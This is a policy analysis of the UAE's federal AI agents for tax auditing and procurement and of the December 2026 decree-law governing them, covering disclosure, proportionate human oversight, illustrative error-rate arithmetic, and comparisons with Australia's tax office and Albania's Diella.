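The main safeguards in these months were the ordinary tax and procurement rules. The auditor still had to be an FTA employee, and the officials named in a ministry's approval matrix still had to approve its contracts. Those rules determine who is responsible, but not how carefully that person must check work prepared by software.

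### What the December decree-law provides

The government announced the decree-law on 8 December. The fullest account is an Arabic report from the state news agency WAM, *حكومة الإمارات تصدر مرسوماً بقانون اتحادي* (2026). Neither it nor the English reports give the law's number or the date it takes effect. No published copy of the articles has been found, so the analysis below relies on summaries, and the exact legal wording could change some of the answers.

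Part of the decree-law allows federal entities to use AI to carry out their functions and make decisions without amendments to each existing law. Otherwise, a taxpayer might argue that tax legislation written for human auditors doesn't let the FTA rely on an agent. The decree-law largely removes this kind of argument under every federal law.

AI systems may assist an entity but not replace it. The entity remains responsible, and using an AI system doesn't transfer or delegate any of its powers.

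AI also may not take the entity's place in exercising discretionary power. It may analyse information and prepare recommendations for the person who chooses.

Before and during use, the entity must assess and classify the risks and check that the system suits the task. The two May agents are already in use, so if the law covers existing systems, their owners may have to assess them late. The announcement lists no risk categories and appears to let each entity classify its own system. Self-classification is a weakness because a lower risk rating justifies lighter oversight, and the government judges the same entities on how fast they adopt AI.

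**Disclosure.** If AI plays a substantial part in preparing a decision or procedure that has legal consequences for a particular person, the entity must tell that person. WAM adds that this is subject to confidentiality, security and information protection. The English summaries from Al Amir and TAG 91.1's *UAE issues law regulating use of AI in federal entities* leave out that qualification. It could matter a lot in tax, because the FTA has reasons to hide how it finds errors.

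The duty is also narrow. A line at the bottom of an assessment stating that AI helped prepare it might be enough. The trader would then know to look for a machine's mistake, but not that the agent never opened the customs records.

The use of AI must not undermine existing procedures, deadlines or rights to complain, object, appeal or ask for a review. Taxpayers can still appeal and suppliers can still complain as before, but the announcement doesn't mention any new right, such as having a person redo a decision without the agent.

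Entities may give AI systems data only for an authorised purpose, and must respect the data's classification and prevent unauthorised access, use, disclosure or changes. A procurement agent that used a bidder's profit margin from one ministry's tender to draft another ministry's tender would probably break this rule.

The law applies to federal entities, their committees, and outside organisations or people to whom they entrust government tasks. A ministry therefore can't avoid the law by having a contractor run the agent, and the law should also apply to the ministry's procurement committee. It doesn't cover private businesses' own use of AI or any use in the free zones. However, the Cabinet can regulate AI in some professions that federal entities supervise, possibly including the licensed tax agents who represent businesses before the FTA.

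The Cabinet is to issue general rules on how entities use and evaluate AI systems and who is responsible for supervising them. It can also issue special rules for particular entities, sectors or activities, based on a submission from the head of the entity. The FTA could therefore ask for its own rules on audits, but the announcement does not indicate whether these would have to be stricter than the general ones. The government has given no date for any of these rules.

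### An exemption that could cover the agents

WAM reports that the law exempts uses of AI that only generate content, analyse information or make suggestions, as long as the system can't independently determine the course of the work or carry out procedures with tools or other systems. Neither TAG 91.1 nor Al Amir mentions this exemption.

The exemption makes sense for a tool such as FTAGPT, which answers employees' questions about tax law. Requiring a risk assessment every time someone asks a chatbot to summarise a page would be excessive.

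The two agents should fall outside the exemption if they are agents as the government uses the word. Software that selects on its own which file to open next is determining the course of its work, even if it can't send a letter or change a record.

But the launch text describes work that sounds a lot like analysis and suggestions. If the tax auditing agent only runs a fixed set of checks and shows the results to an auditor, the FTA could argue that the decree-law doesn't cover it. The duties to oversee the system and disclose its part in a decision would then not apply, at least under this law.

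This could matter most for software that scores taxpayers by risk. A program that takes in a tax return and produces a score between 1 and 100 is probably exempt because it doesn't plan or use tools, even though its score may determine who gets audited.

The exemption also depends on how an entity uses a system. The same agent might be exempt when it summarises a bid for an employee but covered when it searches the supplier registry and writes to the bidder. Entities will need to know which uses are exempt, and the Cabinet's rules should spell this out.

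### "Human review" and "proportionate" oversight

According to The National's summary of the law, AI-generated decisions, recommendations and procedures "need human review", which might suggest that a person must approve every case. TAG 91.1 and Al Amir wrote instead that human oversight must be proportionate, a standard that might let a ministry check some cases carefully and others hardly at all.

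The Arabic announcement makes AI outputs subject to human "review and oversight" in proportion to the nature of the use, the level of risk and the system's autonomy. It also permits different forms of oversight, under rules to come, which suggests that a person won't have to approve every output. The National's summary is consistent with the announcement but leaves out the factors that determine how much review a case gets.

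The Arabic version of the same sentence makes an exception where existing legislation expressly bars an entity from making a decision or carrying out a procedure automatically. This most naturally means that entities can otherwise make decisions automatically, without a person approving each case, as long as people supervise in some way and the decisions don't involve discretion.

Suppose the tax auditing agent flags 10,000 mismatches in a quarter, of which 100 are wrong, and an auditor needs five minutes to check each one. For simplicity, suppose the auditor catches every mistake, though real reviewers miss some.

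| | Approve every flag | Check a 5% sample |
|---|---|---|
| Flags checked | 10,000 | 500 |
| Staff time | About 833 hours | About 42 hours |
| Wrong flags found | 100 | About 5 |
| Wrong flags that reach businesses | 0 | About 95 |

The sample is still useful. From five mistakes in 500, the FTA can estimate that about 1% of the flags are wrong, and if the five have a common cause, it can fix the agent. But this mainly helps the businesses that the agent checks next quarter, and the 95 that have already received a wrong query have to resolve it themselves.

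Reviewing only a sample may be acceptable for queries if each is a short message that a business can answer in ten minutes. It would be a bad way to issue tax assessments, since a business may have to pay before an outside committee hears its objection. A sensible "proportionate" rule would therefore allow sampling for queries but require approval of each assessment. The announcement doesn't include such a rule, though it is compatible with one.

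The law requires more supervision the more an agent does by itself, which also limits how much time the government can save. An entity that lets an agent do more so that its staff can do other work may have to assign some of them to supervise the agent.

### Four decisions under the law

The table applies the announced provisions to four decisions, assuming that the agents are not exempt. The Cabinet's rules could be stricter.

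| Decision | Does it involve discretion? | What the agent could do | What a person would still have to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing whom to audit | Yes | Rank taxpayers and give reasons | Choose whom to audit |
| Flagging a mismatch | Usually not | Find the mismatch and perhaps send a query | Supervise, possibly through samples or alerts |
| Setting a tax assessment or penalty | Sometimes | Calculate amounts and draft reasons | Make any discretionary choice and oversee the rest |
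| Recommending a winning bid | Yes, where it involves judging quality | Compare bids and recommend one | Judge the bids and approve the award |

#### Choosing whom to audit

This is the clearest case of discretion, because tax law leaves the choice to the FTA's "sole discretion". An agent may rank businesses, but only the FTA may choose among them.

An agent's recommendation can be hard to tell from a decision. If the agent ranks 5,000 businesses and the FTA always audits the top 200, an employee's signature on the list doesn't change much. The FTA would have a better case that its staff make the decisions if they looked at the agent's reasons, sometimes skipped a business near the top and picked others from further down. Records of how often they depart from the ranking would be good evidence of who is choosing.

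A business might argue that the FTA must tell it about the ranking because an audit notice has legal consequences. The notice can, for example, give the FTA more time to finish an audit. The FTA could reply that revealing the agent's part would help people avoid audits, and the confidentiality qualification gives it a decent argument. The business also can't challenge the decision to audit it, and the decree-law doesn't change that because it preserves only existing rights. Taxpayers therefore have the least recourse against a bad recommendation when the FTA is choosing whom to audit, which is also the decision that involves the most discretion.

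#### Flagging a mismatch

Comparing two totals is arithmetic and involves no choice between lawful answers, so the law would probably let the agent do it alone, with people checking samples.

The answer is less clear if the agent also acts on the mismatch. A flag that stays on an auditor's screen does little harm, but a letter to the business might have legal effects. If the letter is correct, it could arguably start the period in which a business must disclose an underpayment it has discovered. The FTA should therefore classify the letter as riskier than the flag, even though the same software produces both.

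#### Setting a tax assessment or penalty

Some assessments involve discretion. In the earlier example of the shop that lost its sales records, the agent may recommend one of the two estimates, but an employee must choose between them.

Other assessments are hard but don't involve discretion. In the earlier example of an exporter whose customs record showed 40 crates instead of 50, the auditor had to work out what had happened to the other ten. The evidence may be poor, but whether those crates left the country is a question of fact, and the law doesn't let the FTA choose the answer. The ban on AI exercising discretion might therefore not stop an agent from deciding it.

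This is probably the largest gap in the ban. Many tax disputes are about what happened, and a wrong finding of fact costs a business as much as a bad use of discretion. The trader would have to rely on the other provisions, especially the duty to match oversight to risk.

A similar distinction applies to penalties. The fine for missing an electronic invoicing deadline is a fixed monthly amount, so the FTA has no discretion over the amount once it has established that a business missed the deadline. An agent might be able to issue such a fine automatically if no law expressly forbids it. The rule that an auditor must be an employee is probably not an express ban on automatic fines, though a court could disagree. If the FTA can choose whether to impose a penalty or how large to make it, a person must decide.

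The duty to disclose is strongest here because an assessment or a fine clearly has legal consequences for a particular person. If an agent did most of the work on it, the FTA should have to disclose that.

#### Recommending a winning bid

The law expressly allows AI to prepare recommendations, so the procurement agent may suggest a winner. The officials who approve the award must still decide, but much of the discretion comes earlier, when somebody scores the technical quality of each bid.

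In the invented tender for scanning an archive, both bidders got 80 out of 100 for technical quality, and Bidder B won by 79.6 points to 71.0. Technical quality carries 45% of the weight, so if an agent gave B's plan 60 instead, B's total would fall by 9 points to 70.6 and Bidder A would win by 0.4 points.

An official who sees only "A: 71.0, B: 70.6" can check the addition and approve the award without considering whether B's plan deserved 60 or 80. The agent's judgement would then determine the winner, even though a person formally made the decision. The ban on AI exercising discretion would have little effect in procurement unless staff marked the technical part themselves or read the bids closely enough to change the agent's marks.

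Calculating price points involves no discretion because the formula fixes them once the bids are in, so ordinary software can do it and staff can check a few of the results. Recording the In-Country Value score also involves no discretion if the agent only copies it from a certificate, but an employee should still check every certificate because a misread score can change the winner.

B would also want to know that an agent had marked its bid. The ministry could argue that the award has legal consequences only for the winner, and that B merely failed to get a contract. B could answer that the decision rejected its bid and started its five-day deadline to complain. The announcement doesn't resolve this. If a ministry waits for the Cabinet's rules before telling losing bidders, they may find out too late to complain.

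## What is known about accuracy and results

As of early December 2026, no published figures had been found on either agent's accuracy, time savings or number of cases handled. The only official claim about results is the sentence about the tax auditing agent that the Dubai Media Office published on launch day, which contains no numbers.

The government may have unpublished figures. According to maktoum.ae, the FTA's board reviewed the authority's AI initiatives, including their impact on performance, three weeks before the launch. Middle East AI News argued at the launch that the programme is measurable because each of the four agents does a high-volume job whose outcomes the government can track. This is right in principle, since the FTA should know how long its audits take and how many tax assessments it later reverses, and it could compare audits with and without the agent.

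The September progress review may partly explain the lack of reported results. TAG 91.1 listed the results of the programme's first phase as building capabilities, surveying government services and setting priorities, and placed the use of agentic AI in the second phase. The agents from May might have been too new or too small to count as a result, or the summary might have left them out.

### Targets

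Gokulan reports that, under the strategy the Cabinet approved on 25 November, the government aims to cut the time it takes to complete its operations by at least 50% and improve the quality and accuracy of its outputs by 90%. These are targets for the whole federal government, not results that any agent has achieved.

The accuracy target is also hard to interpret. Suppose 10 of every 100 letters from an office contain a mistake. If the target means 90% fewer mistakes, the office has to get down to 1 in 100. If it means 90% accuracy, the office already meets it. A literal 90% increase in accuracy is impossible, because the office would have to go from 90 correct letters out of 100 to 171. The first reading makes the most sense, but measuring it requires a count of mistakes from before the office started using agents, and the government has not published one.

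The speed target is easier to measure than the accuracy target and can work against it. An auditor who stops opening attachments will finish sooner, and the time saved will appear in the figures within weeks. A customs record that the auditor missed may be discovered only months later, when the trader contests the assessment.

### Figures on use and service

The state oil company ADNOC's figures from the launch retreat, more than 115 agents and 80% utilisation, measure use. The official account doesn't define the 80%, which could be the share of employees who used an agent at least once or the share of tasks in which someone used one.

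Either share could be high at an office whose agents make many mistakes. Two accounts offices that run every invoice through an agent could both report 100% use, even if one agent misreads 1 invoice in 1,000 and the other misreads 1 in 20. High use could also be a bad sign if staff have stopped checking anything themselves. ADNOC is a company with its own systems, so its figures are very weak evidence about the two federal agents.

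The FTA publishes plenty of numbers about its other work:

- Refund requests took an average of one minute and ten seconds to process in the first quarter of 2026, and the "system readiness index" for the tourist kiosks reached 100%, according to Gulf News' *Smart kiosks, digital invoices cut processing times in UAE’s evolving tax ecosystem*.
- Customer happiness reached 93% in 2025, as Al Bayan's *46 مليار درهم إيرادات ضريبة القيمة المُضافة و«الانتقائية» عام 2025* (2026) reported from the FTA's annual report.
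- Inspectors made about 103,680 visits to local markets in the first half of 2026, 21% more than a year earlier, according to the newspaper Emarat Al Youm.

These figures measure speed, availability, satisfaction and activity, but none of them counts wrong decisions. The first-contact rate that the UAE Ministry of Finance reports for its call centre doesn't either, because a call may count as resolved if the caller gets a wrong answer and never rings back.

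On-time compliance was growing in 2026, as The National reported in *UAE corporate tax revenue jumps by a third to Dh46.5bn in 2025* (2026). The launch text had promised better compliance, but this growth doesn't show that the tax auditing agent improved it. Corporate tax is so new that many businesses have filed only one or two returns, and they would probably have become more punctual anyway. A business can also file on time and still get its tax wrong. To measure the agent's effect, the FTA would have to compare businesses whose returns the agent reviewed with similar businesses whose returns it did not review.

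### How many flags could be wrong

As an illustration, suppose the agent checks one return from each of the 587,000 VAT registrants that the FTA had in April 2026. Suppose also that 2% of the returns contain an error, and that the agent finds 90% of those errors and wrongly flags 1% of the correct returns. These percentages are invented.

1. Of the 587,000 returns, 11,740 contain an error. The agent flags about 10,570 of them and misses about 1,170.
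2. The other 575,260 returns are correct. The agent flags 1% of them, or about 5,750.
3. That makes about 16,320 flags in total, of which about 35% are wrong.
4. If an auditor spends 15 minutes on each flag, the review takes about 4,080 hours, or roughly a year's work for two people.

An agent that wrongly flags only 1% of correct returns will still be wrong in more than a third of its flags, because correct returns outnumber incorrect ones by 49 to 1.

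The result depends heavily on the assumptions. In this table, the agent still finds 90% of real errors.

| Returns with a real error | Correct returns wrongly flagged | True flags | False flags | Share of flags that are wrong | Hours of review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1% | 10,570 | 5,750 | 35% | 4,080 |
| 2% | 3% | 10,570 | 17,260 | 62% | 6,960 |
| 0.5% | 1% | 2,640 | 5,840 | 69% | 2,120 |
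| 10% | 1% | 52,830 | 5,280 | 9% | 14,530 |

The same agent can therefore look excellent or terrible depending on what share of taxpayers make mistakes. The FTA would need to know that share before it could judge the agent, and the best way to estimate it is to audit a random sample of returns.

A single accuracy figure would not help much either. In the first row, the agent is right about 98.8% of all returns, but software that never flagged anyone would be right about 98% of them. It would be more useful to report the share of flags that auditors confirm and the share of real errors that the agent finds.

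The totals also grow if the agent runs more often. If each business files four returns a year and the rates stay the same, the agent would produce about 23,000 wrong flags and 16,300 hours of review annually.

Procurement needs a different calculation because a tender has few bidders but many figures. If an agent reads a total of 100 prices, dates and scores from five bids with 99.5% accuracy per figure, and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one error is about 39%. At 99.9% accuracy, the chance falls to about 10%. Most errors wouldn't change the winner, but a misread local-value score could.

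### Whether a reviewer would catch the mistakes

Those 4,080 hours are useful only if the auditors can tell which flags are wrong. People sometimes accept a computer's suggestion too readily, which psychologists call automation bias. If the auditors in the illustration caught 70% of the wrong flags, about 1,730 businesses would still receive an unjustified query, compared with about 290 if they caught 95%.

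Reviewers may also dismiss a correct flag, for example after dismissing five wrong ones in a row. If they dismissed 5% of the true flags, about 530 real errors would get through. Reviewing flags also doesn't catch the 1,170 errors that the agent missed, because those returns never reach an auditor.

Measuring how many errors the agent misses would take a lot of auditors' time. The agent clears about 570,680 returns in the illustration, so only about 1 in 490 of them contains an error. If auditors rechecked 1,000 cleared returns at random, they would expect to find about two with errors. The FTA would need a much larger sample to estimate the total with any confidence, and a proper recheck of each return takes much longer than 15 minutes.

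No known figures show how well FTA auditors or federal procurement staff catch AI mistakes, though commentators in the UAE have raised the issue. *Are AI tools making tax professionals less capable?* (2025), a column in The National, discusses how growing dependence on these tools affects the people who use them. In *When AI lightens the workload, decisions get heavier*, Al Hassan (2026) argues that institutions need to preserve human judgement and accountability to maintain trust. These worries are reasonable, but opinion pieces are not evidence of how often auditors approve incorrect findings.

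The FTA could test fairly easily whether its auditors catch wrong flags. It could mix 100 flags that it knows to be wrong into a month's work, without telling the auditors which ones they are, and count how many they reject. It could then repeat the test with five minutes per flag instead of fifteen. A ministry could run a similar test on an old tender by changing one digit in the agent's summary of a bid and seeing whether the evaluators notice. The December decree-law requires human oversight in proportion to risk, and these tests would show whether a particular kind of oversight works.

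### The audit of AI at Australia's tax office

The Australian Taxation Office (ATO) is a reasonable comparison for the tax auditing agent because it uses AI to assess, among other things, the risk that taxpayers are breaking the rules. In February 2025 the Australian National Audit Office (ANAO) published an audit of how the ATO manages its AI. The auditors rated the ATO's arrangements as only partly effective in all three areas they examined: governance, the design and introduction of models, and monitoring.

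In May 2024, the Australian Taxation Office (ATO) was using 43 AI models of its own. By August, 74% of its models in use had no completed data ethics assessment, although the ATO's own rules required one. The auditors also found no evidence that anyone was continuously monitoring and reporting how well the 14 models introduced since July 2023 performed.

The ATO had done somewhat better with its models for work-related expenses, which employees can deduct from their taxable income. It had assessed two potential biases and carried out some monitoring and evaluation. But its regular reports left out figures from before the models were introduced, so they couldn't show what difference the models had made.

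The ATO welcomed the audit and accepted all seven recommendations (ATO, 2025). It was already developing a way to monitor the performance of all its models and planned to introduce it by December 2026. ANAO has listed the ATO's handling of data as a possible subject for another audit (*Data governance in the Australian Taxation Office*).

The 2025 audit of the ATO shows that a large tax authority can run dozens of models without good records of how they perform. It assessed how the ATO managed its models and did not measure how often they were wrong, so it does not show that they were inaccurate. The auditor-general wrote that her office still had to build the skills to test AI tools more deeply.

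The FTA faces the same risk, especially as the UAE government assesses its officials on how fast they adopt AI. The percentages don't apply to the FTA, because they describe another authority's models in 2024 rather than an AI agent in 2026, and the FTA may keep much better records.

The warning about missing baselines is perhaps the most useful. If the FTA didn't measure its audits before May 2026, it can still recover some figures from old case files, such as how long each audit took and whether the taxpayer won an appeal, but not the number of errors that nobody noticed at the time. It might therefore never know whether the agent misses more errors than its auditors did.

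Australia's Robodebt scheme, which turned out to be unlawful, is an older example of automated matching that went badly wrong. In the late 2010s the government took welfare recipients' annual income from tax records, spread it evenly over the year and demanded money back if the result didn't match what they had reported each fortnight. Someone who worked for six months and properly claimed benefits for the other six could appear to have underreported their income.

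The computers in Australia's Robodebt scheme did the arithmetic correctly but followed a bad rule, and people who received debt demands had to prove them wrong. UAE taxpayers also have to prove that their returns are accurate, so a bad matching rule could do similar harm. Robodebt did not depend on modern AI, so it doesn't show how often an AI agent would make mistakes.

### Albania's AI "minister"

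The best-known case of AI in procurement is in Albania, where Prime Minister Edi Rama gave a system called Diella the title of minister and responsibility for public procurement in September 2025. More than a year later, no figures had come to light on any tenders evaluated by Diella, and the government was still describing AI in procurement largely as a plan.

In November 2026, Albania presented a new system of central purchasing. Technology is to support every step while people continue to make the decisions, according to the Media and Information Agency's *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar*. 24 Orë's *Ministrja Diella prezanton modelin e ri të Prokurimeve të Përqendruara* reported that Diella's part in the presentation was a video message. A second virtual assistant, Gjoni, is to join Diella in the new system, according to 24 Orë's *Prokurimet publike me asistent të ri virtual*.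 24 Orë's *Rama* reported that Rama still described procurement run entirely by AI as an aim that month.

Reports differ on when AI will start work on tenders. The Media and Information Agency's undated *Inteligjenca artificiale në prokurimet publike* reports that the economy minister, Delina Ibrahimaj, aims for the autumn of the following year. Abc News' *Fondet do gjurmohen nga tenderi te fiskalizimi* (2026) reported in October that she expected it to start that autumn.

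Journalists have also made allegations about the people behind the project, though these don't address how well the software compares bids. Sula (2026), in *Albanie : l'arnaque Diella, une IA pour cacher la corruption*, alleges that Diella was a cover for a plan to embezzle money. 24 Orë's *OCCRP* relays a report by the Organized Crime and Corruption Reporting Project, a network of investigative journalists, that the agency that created Diella is under investigation over rigged tenders and cooperation with a criminal group.

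There is therefore no Albanian error rate to apply to the UAE's procurement agent, and the allegations there are not evidence about UAE officials. Albania's timeline is more relevant, since the country gave its software a minister's title at least a year before AI had a settled role in tenders. The UAE's procurement agent could be at a similarly early stage.

### The case for the agents and the OECD listing

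An agent that is wrong in 35% of its flags could still be very useful. If auditors spent the same 15 minutes on each of 16,320 randomly chosen returns, they would find at most about 330 with errors, because only 2% of returns contain one. The agent's list of 16,320 returns would include about 10,570 with real errors, or 32 times as many. The FTA already uses AI to assess risk, so its current choices are presumably much better than random and the agent's real advantage would be smaller. The list would still be valuable as long as auditors check each flag rather than assume it is correct.

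Agents could also make audits more consistent, because they can apply the same checks to every trader. Two auditors may disagree about whether a set of shipping papers proves an export, and a tired auditor may skip a page that a fresh one would read. But AI models sometimes give different answers to the same question. The FTA could test for this by running 500 returns through the agent twice and counting how many results change. An agent can also make the same mistake every time, which would affect every trader with the same kind of document.

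The National's *The UAE is on a journey* (2026), an editorial from launch day, makes the broader case for going ahead. It predicts that the technology will speed up approvals while people remain central to public service, and it calls the two-year timetable ambitious but a chance to learn "what works and what doesn't". That is a good argument for a trial if someone measures the results. If the government doesn't publish them, taxpayers and suppliers will have to rely on its account of what worked.

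The opposing concern appears in a database of AI incidents and hazards run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. Its entry *UAE Plans Massive Government Automation with Agentic AI* (2026) lists the April plan as an "AI hazard" because autonomous decisions on this scale could plausibly lead to mismanagement, violations of rights or disrupted services. The plan is not listed as an "incident" because, according to the entry, no harm had occurred.

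An AI system generated the reasoning in the OECD listing, and the page has a warning not to report it as the official view of the OECD or its members. The reasoning is based on news articles from 23 April, four weeks before the launch, so it can't be an assessment of either agent. The risk it describes is real, but would apply to almost any government with a similar plan.

If the tax auditing agent led the FTA to charge a business for tax it didn't owe, that would be actual harm and could qualify as an incident. But the database works from news reports, so the case would probably appear there only if the business found out that an agent was involved and a journalist wrote about it.
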